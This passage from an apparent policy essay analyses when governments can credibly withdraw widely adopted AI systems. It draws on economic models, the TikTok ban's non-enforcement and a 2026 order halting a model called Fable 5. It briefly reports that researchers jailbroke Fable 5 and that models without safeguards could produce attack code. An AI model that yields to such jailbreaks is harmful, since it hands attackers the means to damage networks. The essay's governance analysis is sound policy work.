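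Regulators could require critical services to report how long they need to switch away from an AI system and to demonstrate it in drills. If every hospital had shown that it could switch within ten minutes, an official could order an immediate stop with some confidence. Without those results, the official would have to guess how many patients the order might harm.

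## Whether governments would use the power, and use it well

Even if every hospital could switch from an AI system to nurses within ten minutes, an official would still have to order the withdrawal. That decision gets harder as more people depend on the system, so officials might not use a lawful and workable withdrawal right when it is most needed. They can also use the power too readily, to punish a company or to get something from it.

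### Why an operator might ignore the threat

A government's threat to withdraw an AI system may not be credible if many people depend on it. The more people rely on the system, the greater the losses from stopping it. When a danger appears, the government weighs those losses against the harm a shutdown would prevent. The operator can foresee this and expects the government to leave a popular system running, so the threat gives it little reason to spend money on safety.

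The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away. But they expect the government to want to protect any houses that are built, so they build, and the government then adds the levees. Kydland and Prescott called such a plan time-inconsistent, because the government has good reasons to abandon it later even though it was sensible to make.

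In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why governments often act late. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Stopping a system also does more harm when its users have forgotten how to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using an AI assistant for colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in about 22% of patients, down from 28% before they started using it. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

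Governments could lose skills in a similar way. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that delegating work to AI becomes harder to reverse as governments cut the staff who used to do it. Their experiment measured opinions rather than skills, by showing people in Britain descriptions of AI in tax offices, welfare services and bail decisions. Descriptions of efficiency gains raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. Descriptions that raised problems such as dependence on the system sharply lowered both. Voters might therefore support paying for a fallback if they heard about the risk early enough.

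Dependence does not always stop a government from acting. Nuclear plants produced more than a fifth of Germany's electricity in 2010, yet the government ordered the seven oldest offline within days of the Fukushima disaster. It could do this because other power stations had spare capacity, and it gave the remaining plants years to close. A company launching a model also does not know how popular it will be or who will be in office when something goes wrong. The threat of withdrawal probably weakens as a system spreads but does not disappear.

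### How adoption changes the decision

Suppose withdrawing a dangerous model would avoid $10 billion of harm. Its users would lose $0.4 billion for every 1% of the country's organisations that had adopted it, and the government would owe the operator $3 billion in compensation. Rivals would gain the sales the operator lost, so the country as a whole would lose only what the users lose.

| Adoption | Users' loss | Net gain to the country | Net gain if the government also counts compensation |
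|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| 20% | $8 billion | $2 billion | −$1 billion |
| 30% | $12 billion | −$2 billion | −$5 billion |

A government that considers only the cost to the country would withdraw the model at any adoption below 25%, where users' losses reach $10 billion. A government that also worries about its budget would withdraw it only below 17.5%, where users lose $7 billion and compensation makes up the other $3 billion. Between those two levels, the second government would leave the model running even though the country would be better off without it.

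Above 25%, leaving the model running is the right decision, just as building levees is right once people live on the flood plain. The mistake happened earlier, when the operator launched the model without safeguards. If spending $1 billion on them would have removed the danger, the country would have wanted the operator to do it. But an operator that expects to pass 25% quickly can skip them, and it has a reason to cut its prices until it gets there.

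A fallback that halves users' losses would double both thresholds, to 35% and 50%, which would help more than any change to compensation. If a separate fund paid the $3 billion, so that officials could ignore it, the lower threshold would rise only from 17.5% to 25%.

These results assume that the harm stays the same however many people use the model. This is plausible for a model that helps criminals break into networks, since a few criminals can do the damage whether or not hospitals use it. But a triage assistant that ranks patients wrongly does more harm with each hospital that installs it, so wide adoption can be a reason to withdraw it. If withdrawal avoided $0.5 billion of harm per percentage point of adoption, the country would gain from stopping the assistant at any level of adoption. A government that also counted the $3 billion in compensation would act only above 30% adoption,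 the point at which the $15 billion of avoided harm equals users' losses plus compensation.

However, officials may not give equal weight to the disruption a shutdown causes and the harm it prevents. Users complain the same day a model goes offline, but people who would have suffered from an attack never find out that the government protected them.

### TikTok stays online

The US TikTok law is a useful test because Congress had already decided to act. The law barred American app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. The Supreme Court upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. According to the ruling, TikTok had more than 170 million American users by then, and Americans uploaded more than 5.5 billion videos to it in 2023.

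ABC News' *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026) reports that TikTok went offline for only 14 hours. President-elect Donald Trump then said he would delay the law. On his first day in office, he told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days. The White House's *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* says he wanted to avoid abruptly shutting down "a communications platform used by millions of Americans".

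The TikTok law allowed a single extension of 90 days, and only if there was evidence of significant progress towards a sale, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026). Trump granted five extensions, which lasted 75, 75, 90, 90 and 120 days according to Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* (2026). The fifth began in September 2025, before the fourth had run out.

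Under the law, a company that kept distributing or hosting TikTok could owe up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores until 13 February 2025, more than three weeks after Trump's first order. They restored it after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. In a later letter, the Justice Department told Google that it had not violated the law and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. Lawfare lists ten companies that received such letters, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

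In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) calls the legal theory behind the letters radical, because it would let a president set aside Congress's foreign-affairs laws whenever they were inconvenient. Whether or not he is right, the size of the penalty did not make the ban credible, because the officials who could impose the penalty could also forgive it.

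TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45% of it. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts estimate it earns from advertising in a year.

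The deal seems unlikely to meet the law's terms. The law forbids an "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the American company, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. ByteDance still owns that algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, which retrains it on American data. Four months before the deal closed, Trump declared it a "qualified divestiture" in the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*. In July 2026, Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* reported that government lawyers had cleared the administration to use the app.

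Two investors in rival companies challenged the extensions and the deal in March 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026), the government replied that the investors had sued too late and that shareholders in competitors had no right to sue over their losses. The court had not decided the case by mid-November.

The law had some effect, since ByteDance would hardly have given up four-fifths of the business for that price without the threat of a ban. But the threat worked as bargaining pressure, and ByteDance may have kept more control than Congress intended.

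TikTok's popularity is also only one possible explanation for the delay. Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell the business in 2020 and later changed his mind, so a different president might have enforced the law. Still, TikTok's users could have moved to Instagram or YouTube, whereas a hospital cannot easily replace software that ranks its patients. If officials hesitated to switch off an entertainment app, they might well hesitate over the triage assistant. But the TikTok law addressed a possible future danger, and officials would probably act faster if patients were already dying.

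### Fable 5 after three days

The June 2026 order fits the threshold argument well. The Trump administration stopped Fable 5 three days after its release, when hardly anyone depended on it and most customers could return to an older model. The order's scope fits too, because Lutnick's letter did not cover Anthropic's older models, which customers had used for longer, even though at least one of them could produce the same attack code. The Pentagon, which had used Claude for much longer, gave itself months to remove it.

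There are other explanations for the timing. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that week, so officials acted when they learned of it. They may have feared what else Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, which would also explain why they spared weaker models. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. The letter also formally restricted only foreigners, who don't vote in American elections, even though Americans lost the model too. One order and one unenforced ban are too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations. A clearer test would be how officials responded to a danger discovered in a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

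Acting early also requires less certainty. In the example above, withdrawing the model at 5% adoption costs users $2 billion and avoids $10 billion of harm if the danger is real, so it is worth doing if the chance of real danger is above 20%. At 20% adoption, users would lose $8 billion, so officials should be more than 80% sure. A fallback that halves users' losses would lower that threshold to 40%.

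This argument is a better defence of the June order than the evidence about the jailbreak. But it would also justify a short stop for almost any new model that a credible source had warned about. It also leaves out the operator's loss, which a large company can survive more easily than a start-up with one product.

### When the power is too easy to use

An official with a grudge against a company can exploit how easy this power is to use. Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its criticism. The June letter came while those lawsuits were pending and gave no reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether the officials who wrote it cared only about security.

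A government can also benefit from a threat it never carries out. The investors challenging the TikTok deal allege that Trump rewarded his allies. According to CBS News, their lawsuit cites reports of a Trump fundraiser at the home of Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, and a deal in which MGX bought $2 billion of a cryptocurrency linked to the president's family. They later claimed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that Trump rejected a legally compliant bid that was $6 billion higher because the bidders had not contributed to him financially. No court has tested these allegations. But the extensions did weaken the ban, and they strengthened Trump's negotiating position by leaving TikTok dependent on his goodwill for a year.

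AI companies face similar pressure. The Atlantic Council warns that an emergency order with no end date can become leverage in negotiations, and proposes that orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The Fable 5 controls lasted less than 30 days, so this rule would not have ended them sooner, but it might have helped Anthropic bargain because the company would have known how long it had to hold out.

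Companies may also tell the government less about weaknesses in their models if cooperation leads to a recall, as Maldonado expects. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that the thresholds for government review not depend on what companies volunteer. This is sensible for routine reports, but it would be odd to ignore a company's warning that its model was about to cause a disaster. A law could instead guarantee companies that promptly report a flaw time to fix it, unless the danger is immediate.

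Foreign customers have the most reason to worry, because they have no vote in the country that controls the model. Maldonado argues that the June order showed them that American AI is a "revocable dependency", and that this helps Chinese developers of open-weight models. A French hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server does not have to worry that Washington will order it cut off, but it also gives up a provider that can repair the model remotely. If the United States uses its power carelessly, it could drive customers to systems that the power does not cover.

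It is not clear that many customers have left. Anthropic's total revenue kept rising after the order, but that includes revenue from American customers, and long contracts could hide a gradual shift. Surveys of foreign hospitals and governments that are choosing a supplier now would be more informative.

### Keeping the option to stop

A withdrawal right can be valuable even if the government never uses it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in a 1974 paper about developing natural areas. A government that preserves a forest can still develop it later, but clearing it is hard to reverse. If officials expect to learn more about the forest's value, they should be more reluctant to clear it than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest.

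Suppose a health service can install a triage assistant in every hospital today. There is a 70% chance that the assistant is safe and worth $100 million, and a 30% chance that it is harmful and costs $150 million. If the hospitals could never remove it, installing it today would be worth $25 million on average. A year's pilot would reveal whether it was safe, but the delay would reduce the value of a safe assistant to $80 million. Waiting is worth 70% of that, or $56 million, so it is better than installing the assistant today. But if the hospitals could remove a harmful assistant after losing only $20 million, installing it today would be worth $64 million, and the health service wouldn't need to wait.

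Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study this choice for a whole economy. In their model, every sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and a sector that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. A sector should adopt the new technology if

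αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × C

The left side is what the sector gains today. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current belief that the new technology is harmful, λ is how quickly a disaster would arrive if it is harmful, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. C is the long-run loss if the sector cannot switch back, combining the old technology's lost output with the net damage from the new one.

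Under reasonable conditions, adoption should start slowly and speed up only once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly if a disaster would be severe. A disaster does more damage as the technology's abilities grow, while a short delay loses little compared with the large benefits still to come.

In this model, withdrawal rights can reduce η. If every hospital were certain to be able to switch back, η would be zero and the right side of the formula would disappear. Hospitals could then adopt the triage assistant as soon as it outperformed their existing methods. A credible withdrawal right with a working fallback is therefore a reason to adopt AI sooner.

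The model understates how hard this is because it assumes that a sector able to switch back does so immediately, before suffering any damage. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. Some faults in a triage assistant may appear only after it has ranked thousands of patients, so a health service that waits for others to go first may learn very little.

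### Remedies for both failures

A remedy that helps a reluctant official to act may also help an overeager one.

| Remedy | If officials are too reluctant | If officials are too eager |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on adoption | Keep the cost of stopping low | Could favour chosen companies |
| Staged rollout | Reveals faults while few people depend on the system | Makes early orders cheap |
| Rehearsed shutdowns | Reduce users' losses and show how large they would be | Make unjustified orders easier |
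| Several suppliers | Let users switch | Make it easier to punish one company |
| Money set aside | Takes compensation out of the decision | Removes a reason for restraint |
| Fixed triggers | Make delay harder to excuse | Rule out orders without stated grounds |
| Independent decision-makers | Are less exposed to angry users | Are less exposed to political grudges |

The first five mostly make a shutdown less disruptive. They are still worth having, since a mistaken order also does less damage when users can cope with it, but they need to come with rules about evidence.

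In the example, a 15% limit on adoption would keep the model below both thresholds. A regulator would have to count every product built on the same model. Otherwise, three triage vendors could each stay under the limit while together making most hospitals dependent on one company. A limit across the whole economy would also deny people many harmless uses. Acemoglu and Lensman find that sector-specific taxes could produce the best pace of adoption, while a uniform policy generally could not. If sector-specific taxes are impractical, they suggest temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm. A hospital might then have to wait for AI triage but could use AI to write appointment letters immediately.

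Staged rollout is a gentler option, because a regulator can raise the limit as evidence accumulates. The health service could begin with ten hospitals of different sizes, rehearse a shutdown in each, and expand only if the nurses coped. Officials would learn from the rehearsals what users would lose in a shutdown. Using several suppliers reduces those losses further if their products run on different models.

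If the government sets up a compensation fund in advance, officials won't have to find $3 billion during an emergency. The law could discourage careless orders by making the agency repay the fund from its own budget when a court finds that there was no good reason to act.

Fixed triggers are harder to get right. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could write economic rules that take effect only after two years, so that politicians couldn't change them to suit the moment. A similar delay would stop a government from weakening a shutdown rule just as a popular model was about to break it. But the TikTok law had a fixed date, and the president declined to enforce it. Courts may not be able to force him to, because in 2023 the Supreme Court held that Texas and Louisiana had no standing to sue the federal government for arresting too few immigrants.

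It may be better to make permission expire. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores for weeks after the president had promised not to enforce the law, because they were unwilling to rely on the promise alone. If an AI system used in emergency care needed an expiring certificate like the one Saparning proposes, many hospitals and insurers would probably be just as cautious about using the system after its certificate lapsed. An official who wanted the system to continue would have to sign the renewal and take responsibility for it. But a slow or hostile agency could close a safe system by doing nothing, so the law should reserve this rule for critical uses and let courts order a decision by a set date.

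Independent decision-makers could help with both failures, much as independent central banks can raise interest rates when politicians would rather not. The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI, the government's AI evaluators, review models, and that BIS restrict a model only after CAISI issues a written finding. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours. This would be a real improvement on the June letter, but the Commerce Secretary supervises both CAISI and BIS. CAISI is also underfunded and has no confirmed director. Evaluators with fixed terms and their own budget would be harder to pressure, though a president might challenge any limit on his power to dismiss them.

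The proposal also requires a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which would prevent officials from acting on a danger before anyone gets hurt. The requirement would not make a reluctant official act, either. To address that, the law could require the official to answer publicly within a few days whenever the evaluators recommend a shutdown. The official could still refuse, but would have to sign and explain the refusal.
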